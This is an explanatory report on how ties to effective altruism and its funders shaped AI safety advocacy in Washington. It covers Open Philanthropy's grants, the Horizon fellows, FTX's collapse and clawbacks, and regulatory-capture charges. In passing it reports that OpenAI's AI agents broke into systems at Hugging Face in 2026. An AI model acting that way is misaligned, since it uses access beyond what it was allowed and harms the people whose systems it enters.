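# How ties to effective altruism affected AI safety advocates during the 2023–2024 surge in AI policy

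## What had AI safety advocates built before 2023, and who paid for it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. It dates back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they think most effective. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the founders wanted to treat charity like a maths problem and work out which causes saved the most lives per dollar. The movement grew during the 2010s in universities, in philanthropy and online, and its main causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare.

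Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future, including from human extinction, is a leading moral priority. Longtermists pay attention to dangers that others dismiss as remote, because human extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Many came to see advanced AI as one of the largest such dangers, and some joined the AI safety field, which consists of the researchers, advocates and funders who try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

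These groups overlap only partly. Many effective altruists give to malaria charities and have no involvement with AI. A researcher can work on AI safety out of fear of a disaster in the next decade, without being a longtermist. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that AI safety is a major focus for only some parts of the movement. Scribner adds that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who run the AI company Anthropic, has identified as an effective altruist, although the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement.

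When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, AI safety advocates with ties to effective altruism had spent several years building policy organisations, mostly with one couple's money. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reported that the couple had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a second large source of money for work on AI risk until it collapsed in November 2022.

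### The organisations and their grants

In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), Open Philanthropy explained why it was funding CSET, a new think tank in Washington. It expected that if AI research kept moving quickly, demands for government action would become more frequent, and that the results would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It wanted well-informed advisers in place before that happened. It also thought that national security officials were too focused on technological superiority, and that a single-minded race for it could make accidents more likely. But it worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too soon and bring on premature regulation.

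The table lists the main Open Philanthropy grants to six organisations up to the end of 2023.

| Organisation | What it does | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, Georgetown University | Research on technology and security | $55m (January 2019), $8m (January 2021), $38.9m (August 2021) |
| RAND Corporation | Policy research, much of it for the US government | $5.5m (April 2023), $10m or $14m for biosecurity (May 2023), $10.5m (October 2023) |
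| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Places technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | $2.9m for what became its first cohort (January 2022) |
| Center for AI Safety | Technical research, field-building and advocacy on extinction risk | $5.2m (November 2022), $4.0m (April 2023), $1.9m (October 2023) |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Research and training in AI governance | $0.45m (2020), $2.5m (December 2021), $3.0m (2023) |
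| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Research on defence and security policy | $0.1m (2020), $5.1m over three years (July 2022) |

These add up to about $155 million, roughly two-thirds of which went to CSET. CSET announced its 2021 increase as $42 million, a figure journalists have repeated, but Open Philanthropy lists $38.9 million for August of that year. Either figure brings CSET's total since 2019 to more than $100 million. By the time of that increase, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, and former employees were working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress.

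CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. He later ran technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and then became chief executive of RAND. Open Philanthropy left all three of its 2023 gifts to RAND to Matheny's discretion. Not all of the money went to AI. Matheny put the April money into a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. Part of the October money went to a new centre for China studies. Press reports put the biosecurity gift at $10 million, while Open Philanthropy lists it as $14 million.

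Horizon was much cheaper and much closer to lawmakers. It grew out of a fellowship that Open Philanthropy had set up under its own name. A 1970 federal law allows nonprofits of this kind to pay the salaries of fellows inside government. Politico's October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing scheme for AI companies. Other current or former fellows were in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Ethics experts told Politico that the arrangement was a conflict of interest, which Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied.

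The remaining three organisations had looser ties. CNAS, like RAND, worked on many subjects and had many donors. GovAI, which began at Oxford, had received about $6 million by the end of 2023, and the grants that Open Philanthropy lists up to February 2025 bring the total to about $13 million. Support for the Center for AI Safety was already ending. In October 2023, five months after it organised the year's best-known warning about AI, it received an exit grant, which Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes as about one year of operational support. A funder directing the whole network as a single campaign would probably not have withdrawn then.

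### Ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy had also funded an AI developer directly. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, a grant of $30 million over three years, and received no equity. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the purpose was more to form a partnership than to provide money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, took a seat on OpenAI's board and planned to visit about once a week to argue for safety research and policy analysis. The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

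According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures of such relationships in August 2017 and took down most of the old ones, citing the privacy of staff and grantees. Its decision-makers still had to consider these relationships before approving a grant, but outsiders now had to find out about them on their own.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, but other links to the company remained in 2023. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company Asana in 2016, and Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both companies. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who had helped found CSET, was an OpenAI director until November 2023.

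The ties to Anthropic were closer. The Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment round that year. He told Politico that any returns would go back into philanthropy. Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors.

Anthropic added another connection in September 2023, when it introduced a trust whose five members had no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists Matheny, Christiano and Zach Robinson, interim head of the EA charity Effective Ventures US, among the founding trustees. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* names Muehlhauser as the person who recommended the $10.5 million gift to RAND in October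 2023. An Anthropic director was therefore recommending money for an Anthropic trustee, Matheny, to spend, which could look bad in print even if neither man gained financially. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

Most of these formal ties have since ended. Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, according to a company statement reproduced in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Muehlhauser left the board in 2024, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. Robinson, by then chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, stopped serving as a trustee in January 2026,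 Anthropic (2026) said. New ties have also formed. Anthropic had hired Karnofsky by February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, and Anthropic announced that the trust has since appointed Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS.

### The policy surge

Governments moved quickly once they took an interest. The main events between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2024 were these:

- **30 May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
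- **September to December 2023.** Schumer hosted the AI Insight Forums, a series of Senate meetings with company heads, researchers and advocates. At least two Horizon fellows were in the room for the September meeting, which was closed to the press and public.
- **30 October 2023.** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
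- **1–2 November 2023.** The United Kingdom held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Politico had reported a few weeks earlier that researchers with EA affiliations largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI.
- **17 November 2023.** OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within five days.
- **February to September 2024.** California's legislature debated and passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

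The 2019 bet had succeeded in one respect, since advisers were already in place when demand for their advice came. Both supporters and critics of the network told Politico that it had grown largely because Washington had so few staff with technical expertise.

### How a tie becomes a liability

A reputational liability is a tie that, once known, makes others trust the holder less or makes the holder harder to work with. The tie need not involve any wrongdoing, or even any influence. Whether it is a liability depends on how officials, journalists and voters behave when they learn of it, which can change even if the tie does not. In 2017 Open Philanthropy listed legitimacy among the benefits of working closely with a leading AI company, because it expected the connection to raise the standing of research on AI risk. By 2023 critics were citing the same connection as a reason to distrust that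 research.

Such a tie can do harm in three ways. Officials may stop hiring, inviting or meeting people because of it (lost access). Listeners may discount an argument because of who paid for it (lost credibility). An organisation may also give up time, money and opportunities to answer accusations or keep its distance from a partner (effort diverted to defence). These harms do not always occur together. A fellow can keep a placement in a senator's office even after colleagues stop believing the fellow's briefings. Matheny's resignation from the Anthropic trust is an example of effort diverted to defence, because he kept his position at RAND but gave up a say in who governs a leading AI company.

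Dependence on one main funder makes this worse, because damage to one member of the network can spread to the rest. Open Philanthropy saw part of the problem early. In a footnote to the 2017 grant page, it said it was reluctant to supply too much of any group's budget because the group might become dependent on it, and the foundation might "come to be seen as more responsible for its actions than we want". OpenAI had other income, so the foundation was comfortable funding it, but it conceded that this was less true of its other grantees in the field.

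Blame can spread from a grantee to its funder, as the footnote describes, and then to everyone else the funder supports. A Senate fellow and a RAND biosecurity researcher may never have met, yet a reporter can connect them in two steps through Open Philanthropy, and can connect both to Anthropic in a third. The shared donor would mean little to a reader if each had half a dozen donors of similar size. RAND and CNAS had broader funding and could point to other donors when reporters called. CSET got nearly all of its money from Open Philanthropy, so it could not disown its funder without losing the means to pay its staff.

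This dependence has outlasted the policy surge. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI called in during 2026 after its AI agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings. That would give safety groups many more potential donors, but much of the money would come from people who made it at the companies those groups are trying to hold to account.

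## What did the collapse of FTX cost AI safety?

FTX was an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies and kept money on deposit. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019. He had previously worked as a trader at Jane Street and started his own trading firm, Alameda Research, where many of the first employees were effective altruists. FTX was valued at $32 billion at its peak, and it ran ads about Bankman-Fried's plan to spend his fortune on good causes. He became effective altruism's best-known donor.

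In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead ran it with a team of four that included William MacAskill. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, by the end of the year, according to a reference page on the EA Forum (2022), effective altruism's main discussion site.

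The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk described a potential conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX no longer had the money, because it had spent, invested or given away much of it. The Future Fund team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The team's resignation letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund, and that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, on the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. He is serving a 25-year sentence.

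### How much of the money was for AI safety

Shortly after the bankruptcy, the New York Times reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. The figure makes FTX look like a far bigger donor to AI safety than it was. According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, $500 million of it went to Anthropic, and the Future Fund had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety. Because the $500 million bought shares, Anthropic did not have to return it when FTX failed.

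The Future Fund made grants totalling around $100 million, roughly a third of it for AI safety. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow’s Mite*, an essay by a former grantee, uses a wider count and puts FTX's charitable donations from 2021 onwards at $190 million, including large sums for biosecurity and effective altruist organisations, plus another $93 million for political causes. On any of these counts, FTX gave AI safety much less than Open Philanthropy had given CSET alone. The larger loss was the money the fund had been expected to give in later years. Nobody can reliably estimate that amount, because it depended on a fortune that consisted partly of stolen deposits.

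The Anthropic shares turned out to be one of FTX's best investments. FTX bought them when Anthropic was worth $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). By early 2024 the stake was about 7.8% of Anthropic, the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) reported, and its value had risen with the AI boom. FTX's bankruptcy estate, which sells the company's remaining assets to pay its debts, then agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake to 24 buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer was an Abu Dhabi investment company, at $500 million, followed by Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, at $100 million, according to The Block. At that price the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

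The proceeds from FTX's investment in an AI company helped to repay customers harmed by the fraud. But the estate valued their claims at November 2022 prices, so anyone who had held bitcoin at FTX missed its later rise.

### Clawbacks

Grantees also risked having to return money they had already received. A bankruptcy estate can claw back payments that a company made before it failed. This applies even to recipients who did nothing wrong, because a gift takes money from creditors and gives them nothing in return. In the United States, estates can most easily recover payments from the 90 days before a bankruptcy, but they can pursue payments going back two years. All of the Future Fund's payments fell within that period. A 1998 federal law protects some charitable donations, but not if the donor intended to defraud creditors.

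FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. By spring 2024 they had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing any of them, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, in which Molly, a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team, summarizes a court-appointed examiner's findings. The lawyers had concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would bring in, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters. Molly (2025) told grantees in *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* that the deadline for new claims had passed in November 2024.

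The collapse did less harm to groups that had not yet spent their grants. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, had received $1.25 million and spent little of it. Within weeks, it announced that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, and it later returned the grant, less legal and administrative expenses. Its *Funding from FTX* (2022) called this a "particularly straightforward decision" because other supporters were happy to fill the gap, and acknowledged that groups that had spent their grants faced a harder question. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) returned everything it had received.

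The Center for AI Safety had a more public dispute with the FTX estate. FTX had sent the group at least $6.5 million between May and September 2022. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported that the group rejected the estate's request for documents about the payments. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that on 25 October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena. The timing was poor because the group was in the news over a fraudster's donations in the week before the Bletchley summit, when governments were most interested in AI safety.

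Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and a conference venue in Berkeley, fared worst among the groups whose cases are public. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote that it had received about $4 million in grants and had spent or committed almost all of it when FTX collapsed. Lightcone offered the FTX estate about $700,000, most of its reserves, but the estate refused. The estate sued Lightcone and its parent charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, on 13 May 2024, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). Lightcone eventually returned about half of what it had received and spent another 15% on lawyers. The defence also took most of Habryka's energy for a year, according to the group's 2024 fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

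Habryka admitted that he ignored some of the estate's messages in 2023 on the advice of several lawyers, and he came to see that advice as a mistake. FTX's complaint against Lightcone cited the unanswered messages.

Individual grantees argued about whether to return their money. *If you received FTX grant money you should return it* argued for giving back every dollar, while *Don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money* held that people could keep what they had earned by doing the work. The *Widow's Mite* essay took a position in between. Its writer had received $33,000 and still had about a fifth of it when FTX failed. The estate did not answer her emails, so she planned to give the remainder to an American food charity, a cause FTX had shown no interest in. As late as January 2026, FTX's recovery trust was appealing a ruling that let a former employee direct $650,000 in bonus pay to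 a non-profit with EA ties, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

### Who replaced the money

Open Philanthropy replaced some of the lost FTX money. It granted the Center for AI Safety a total of $9.2 million in November 2022 and April 2023, more than FTX had sent the center, though the timing alone does not prove that Open Philanthropy meant the grants as a replacement. But it declined when Habryka asked for money to settle with FTX's creditors.

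Lightcone later lost Open Philanthropy's support altogether, because Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it. The fundraising appeal described this as part of a wider effort to avoid damage to Dustin Moskovitz's reputation. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock guessed that FTX caused the change. FTX may have contributed, but Good Ventures had stopped funding nearly all community-building among rationalists, the circle around LessWrong, and that circle had attracted other controversies. Lightcone's budget fell from about $8 million a year to $3 million. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who had both made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, were among the people who kept it going, giving $1 million each in 2023.

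Small projects probably lost more than policy organisations did. The Future Fund had authorised outside "regrantors" to make grants on their own initiative, and these grants had supported many independent AI safety researchers. Someone living on a one-year grant often cannot look for another foundation the way a think tank with fundraising staff can. One grantee had quit a job and moved to another country expecting the money to continue.

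The collapse of FTX mainly left the network in Washington more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, because FTX could have become a second donor on the scale of Open Philanthropy.

### Were the movement's leaders warned?

The most serious accusation after the collapse was that leading effective altruists had heard years earlier that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, and had taken his money and praised him anyway. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among Alameda's early staff, made a version of this accusation in the comments under the resignation letter. Many of those staff left together in 2018. Vaughan wrote that they had complained of reckless risks and of poor controls that did not separate investors' money from the firm's own. Vaughan also wrote that Bankman-Fried had registered the company in his name alone despite an agreement to share ownership. Vaughan believed that this information had spread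 widely among the movement's leaders and that some of the Future Fund team knew of it, but did not claim that any of them knew about fraud at FTX.

Former Alameda employees disagreed about this account in the same thread. One, writing anonymously, called parts of it inaccurate, said there was "no elaborate conspiracy", and pointed out that anybody who had heard Bankman-Fried on a podcast knew about his appetite for risk. Another thought the risk-taking was irrelevant. This person said Bankman-Fried believed rules did not apply to him and that the fraud was entirely in character, but conceded having had one of the most negative views of him at the firm. Even this employee had liked him at first and noticed no red flags. Two of the departing staff said their agreements contained no non-disparagement clause, which weakens Vaughan's suggestion that such clauses had kept the group quiet.

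The resignation letter did not address the earlier complaints. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, later said that an investigation by the law firm Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. That answers an accusation of complicity, but not whether people who had heard about the 2018 dispute should have looked harder at a donor who was about to become one of their largest. According to the employees' accounts, there was enough to justify a closer look.

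This was especially awkward for AI safety because its advocates ask governments to act on early and incomplete signs of danger, and some of the movement's best-known figures appeared to have missed such signs in someone they knew. It gave sceptics a reason to doubt the judgement of the people warning about AI, although misjudging a donor has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Who thought less of effective altruism afterwards

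Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, ran most of the surveys on the question. The table gives the main results.

| Group | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EA members (1,312 people) | December 2022 | Satisfaction with the community down 0.54 points out of 10; 31% had lost substantial trust in leaders; 38% less likely to associate with EA publicly |
| Students who had heard of EA (233 people) | November 2022 to February 2023 | 13 of them (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried |
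| US adults | February to March 2023 | About 99% of those who knew of EA did not mention FTX |
| US adults | October 2023 | 1–3% had really heard of EA, roughly as in May 2022 |

Most of the public had no opinion of effective altruism for the collapse of FTX to change. A YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans had suggested that 22% were familiar with it, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* explains that people often claim to know terms they have never heard. When Rethink Priorities checked whether respondents showed some understanding of the term, the share counted as familiar fell from 16% to 3%, and to about 1% under a stricter test.

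Members of the movement reacted much more strongly. Of the 951 who rated their satisfaction for the periods before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score for the later period and only 4% a higher one. The survey asked them to recall how they had felt a month earlier, which may have exaggerated the drop, but people who had left in disgust were unlikely to fill it in. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) found that average satisfaction had fallen further a year later, from 6.99 to 6.77.

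Members also disagreed about how serious this was. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a summary from June 2023, concluded that FTX had not changed attitudes much overall. But four months later, *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) reported changes in behaviour. New pledges to Giving What We Can had fallen by about 70%. The movement's newsletter had gone from gaining 289 subscribers a month to losing 153, and EA Funds, which pools small donations, had 10% to 20% fewer donors than the year before.

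These falls are large, but FTX's disgrace was only one cause. The movement also lost FTX money that had paid for outreach, Giving What We Can had skipped its usual pledge drive, and other scandals hit the movement in early 2023. AI safety also seems to have suffered less than the rest of the movement. Members who prioritised long-term risks such as AI reported less concern about FTX than those who prioritised global poverty. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which steers many people towards AI work, saw little change in its numbers. Fundraisers thought that appeals for specific causes had hardly suffered. The field could still recruit, and far more people wanted to work in it after ChatGPT came out.

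### Officials and journalists

None of these surveys could measure opinion among the people who mattered most to the policy organisations, because a national sample contains almost no Senate aides or technology reporters. Those aides and reporters were among the few people likely to have heard of both FTX and effective altruism. Among Americans who knew of both, attitudes to EA were about one and a half standard deviations lower than among those who knew only of EA. That gap is very large, but the estimate is highly uncertain because so few respondents knew of both. If it is even roughly right, the collapse badly damaged EA's reputation among the people the policy organisations were trying to reach, even though it did little damage nationally.

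The other evidence on officials is thin. The June 2023 summary repeated claims that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX and called this plausible, but one of its writers suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared. Politicians did have their own reasons to be nervous. Fortune (2023) reported that many had taken FTX money and, after the collapse, gave it to charity or set it aside in case the estate demanded it back. An aide whose boss had just been through that could be wary of another group with FTX among its donors without knowing anything about AI.

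Some advocates responded by no longer calling themselves effective altruists. Thirty-eight percent of members had become less likely to associate with effective altruism in public. This could help them avoid awkward questions, but a reporter who later found the connection could present it as something they had hidden.

The collapse soon made it easy for journalists to describe the movement by its ties to FTX. Gizmodo (2022) called the Future Fund Bankman-Fried's "pet project" in the week of the collapse. He was on trial in October 2023, the month Politico published its investigation of the AI fellows in Congress and news came out about the Center for AI Safety's subpoena. The lawsuit against Lightcone led to more coverage in 2024, including Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, which covered both the FTX money and complaints about the politics of the venue's guests.

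By 2026 the main target was Anthropic. In September the conservative site HotAir published *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026), which attacked AI safety groups as a "clan" with the same financial interests. Strom noted that Bankman-Fried had lobbied for rules on cryptocurrency, and argued that Dario Amodei was now making much the same case for AI. Strom was partly right about the financial history, since FTX provided most of a $580 million funding round in 2022, when Anthropic was still young. But investing in Anthropic did not make Bankman-Fried the source of its ideas, and Amodei had been working on AI safety since before FTX existed. The FTX estate had also agreed to sell most of the shares two years before Strom wrote, to buyers with no connection to effective altruism. The sale ended most of the financial tie, but critics still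 used Bankman-Fried's name against the company.

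## Was the network a case of regulatory capture?

On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon's investigation of the Horizon fellows. By February 2024 it had also published articles on other congressional staff with outside funding, on effective altruists' reputation in Washington, and on two AI safety groups that had begun to lobby. Critics quoted in these articles said that the network obscured who was paying the people who helped write AI laws, that its warnings about extinction drew lawmakers' attention away from harms AI already causes, and that the licensing rules it favoured would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors.

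The term "regulatory capture" has a narrower meaning than people often give it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both conditions must hold, so a company that persuades a senator to support a good law has not captured anyone, and neither has a company that lobbies for a bad law and loses.

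By that definition, the network was not a case of regulatory capture in 2023 and 2024, because Congress never passed the licensing law that was supposed to favour the big companies. The network did have a conflict of interest, and it was less open about its funding than it should have been. The accusation about lawmakers' attention is the hardest to test, and the best experiments on it did not study lawmakers.

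### Who paid the fellows

According to Politico, a 1970 law called the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said fellows first took about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy gets made. They then talked to offices that might want them, and if both sides agreed, Horizon paid the fellow for one or two years. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. The office got a full-time expert at no charge and decided what the fellow worked on.

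Tim Stretton, who runs the congressional oversight programme at the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He also said they should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy's website had listed "drafting legislation" among fellows' duties. The fellow in Senator Blumenthal's office had come straight from a job at OpenAI.

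David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics for many years, was more concerned about secrecy. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a seemingly independent foundation to supply foreign policy experts to Congress.

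Full disclosure would have satisfied Skaggs but not Stretton. To meet Stretton's objection, Horizon would have had to find donors with no stake in AI policy or keep its AI fellows from working on AI legislation, though many offices wanted them for that work.

Zwetsloot answered that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He later told the Chronicle that Horizon turned down donors who wanted to influence specific policies. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still consulting for it. He also called it "misguided" to think that the foundation, its funders or its grantees were acting for money.

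The evidence of concealment is mixed. Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, and Open Philanthropy had published its 2022 grant, so neither was hiding the programme. But Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since then, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy was always meant to be one of several funders, and the magazine named two others. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That would cover more than four years of spending at the rate of Horizon's first year as an independent nonprofit, when it spent $2.66 million.

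Both organisations also said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said it was open to applicants who shared its concern with worldwide catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. It also said it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. By October 2023 this language no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the programme.

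The invitation probably affected who applied, though it was not a test of belief. A programme can end up with like-minded fellows without rejecting anyone for their views. But the fellows were not all alike. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some were sceptical of effective altruism, and some had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones.

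The clearest example of secrecy came from RAND. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups that eBay's founder established. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND received one of its gifts from Open Philanthropy that month. It told Politico that Alstott wanted confidentiality because the proposal was unfinished, and that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its findings. Drafts are often confidential, but this one had already reached enough congressional staff to influence the debate.

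### Technology companies paid for fellows too

Seven weeks after the first article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported on a similar programme with money from the companies themselves. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for 50 years, had sent six AI fellows to the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's funding, and Horizon contributed $150,000. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had suggested the programme to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and helped raise the money. Two of the fellows went to Senators Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows.

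AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked, much as Open Philanthropy had said of Horizon. Stretton objected again, saying that most people would be concerned if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

Google and Facebook also each sponsored a fellow through the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules.

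AAAS took money directly from companies that Congress was thinking of regulating, while Horizon's money came from a foundation whose main donor had invested in one of those companies. The comparison makes it harder to treat Horizon as uniquely sinister, but it does not excuse Horizon, since conflicts of interest matter even when they are common.

Congress accepts such help because it has few experts of its own. In 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on technical questions, and staff budgets have been tight since. An office without a fellow might well turn to a lobbyist for the same advice. Travis Moore, a former House aide, told Bordelon that he once had to ask a big technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill because nobody in Congress could. This made him so uncomfortable that he founded TechCongress, another fellowship programme, which has since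 stopped taking corporate money. Zwetsloot made a similar argument for Horizon, saying that government needed its own experts so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower it.

Nobody has shown that a Horizon fellow changed a bill to suit OpenAI or Anthropic. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was helping with the senator's licensing plan. One of the more suggestive cases came in 2025, when Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers, including AI companies, priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had played a part.

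### Did talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Agenda crowding-out is the charge that attention to extinction risk displaces attention to harms AI already causes. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who attended the September 2023 Insight Forum, made this charge to Politico. Raji worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and said the network's focus was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might not manage both because it has so little time for technology that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention".

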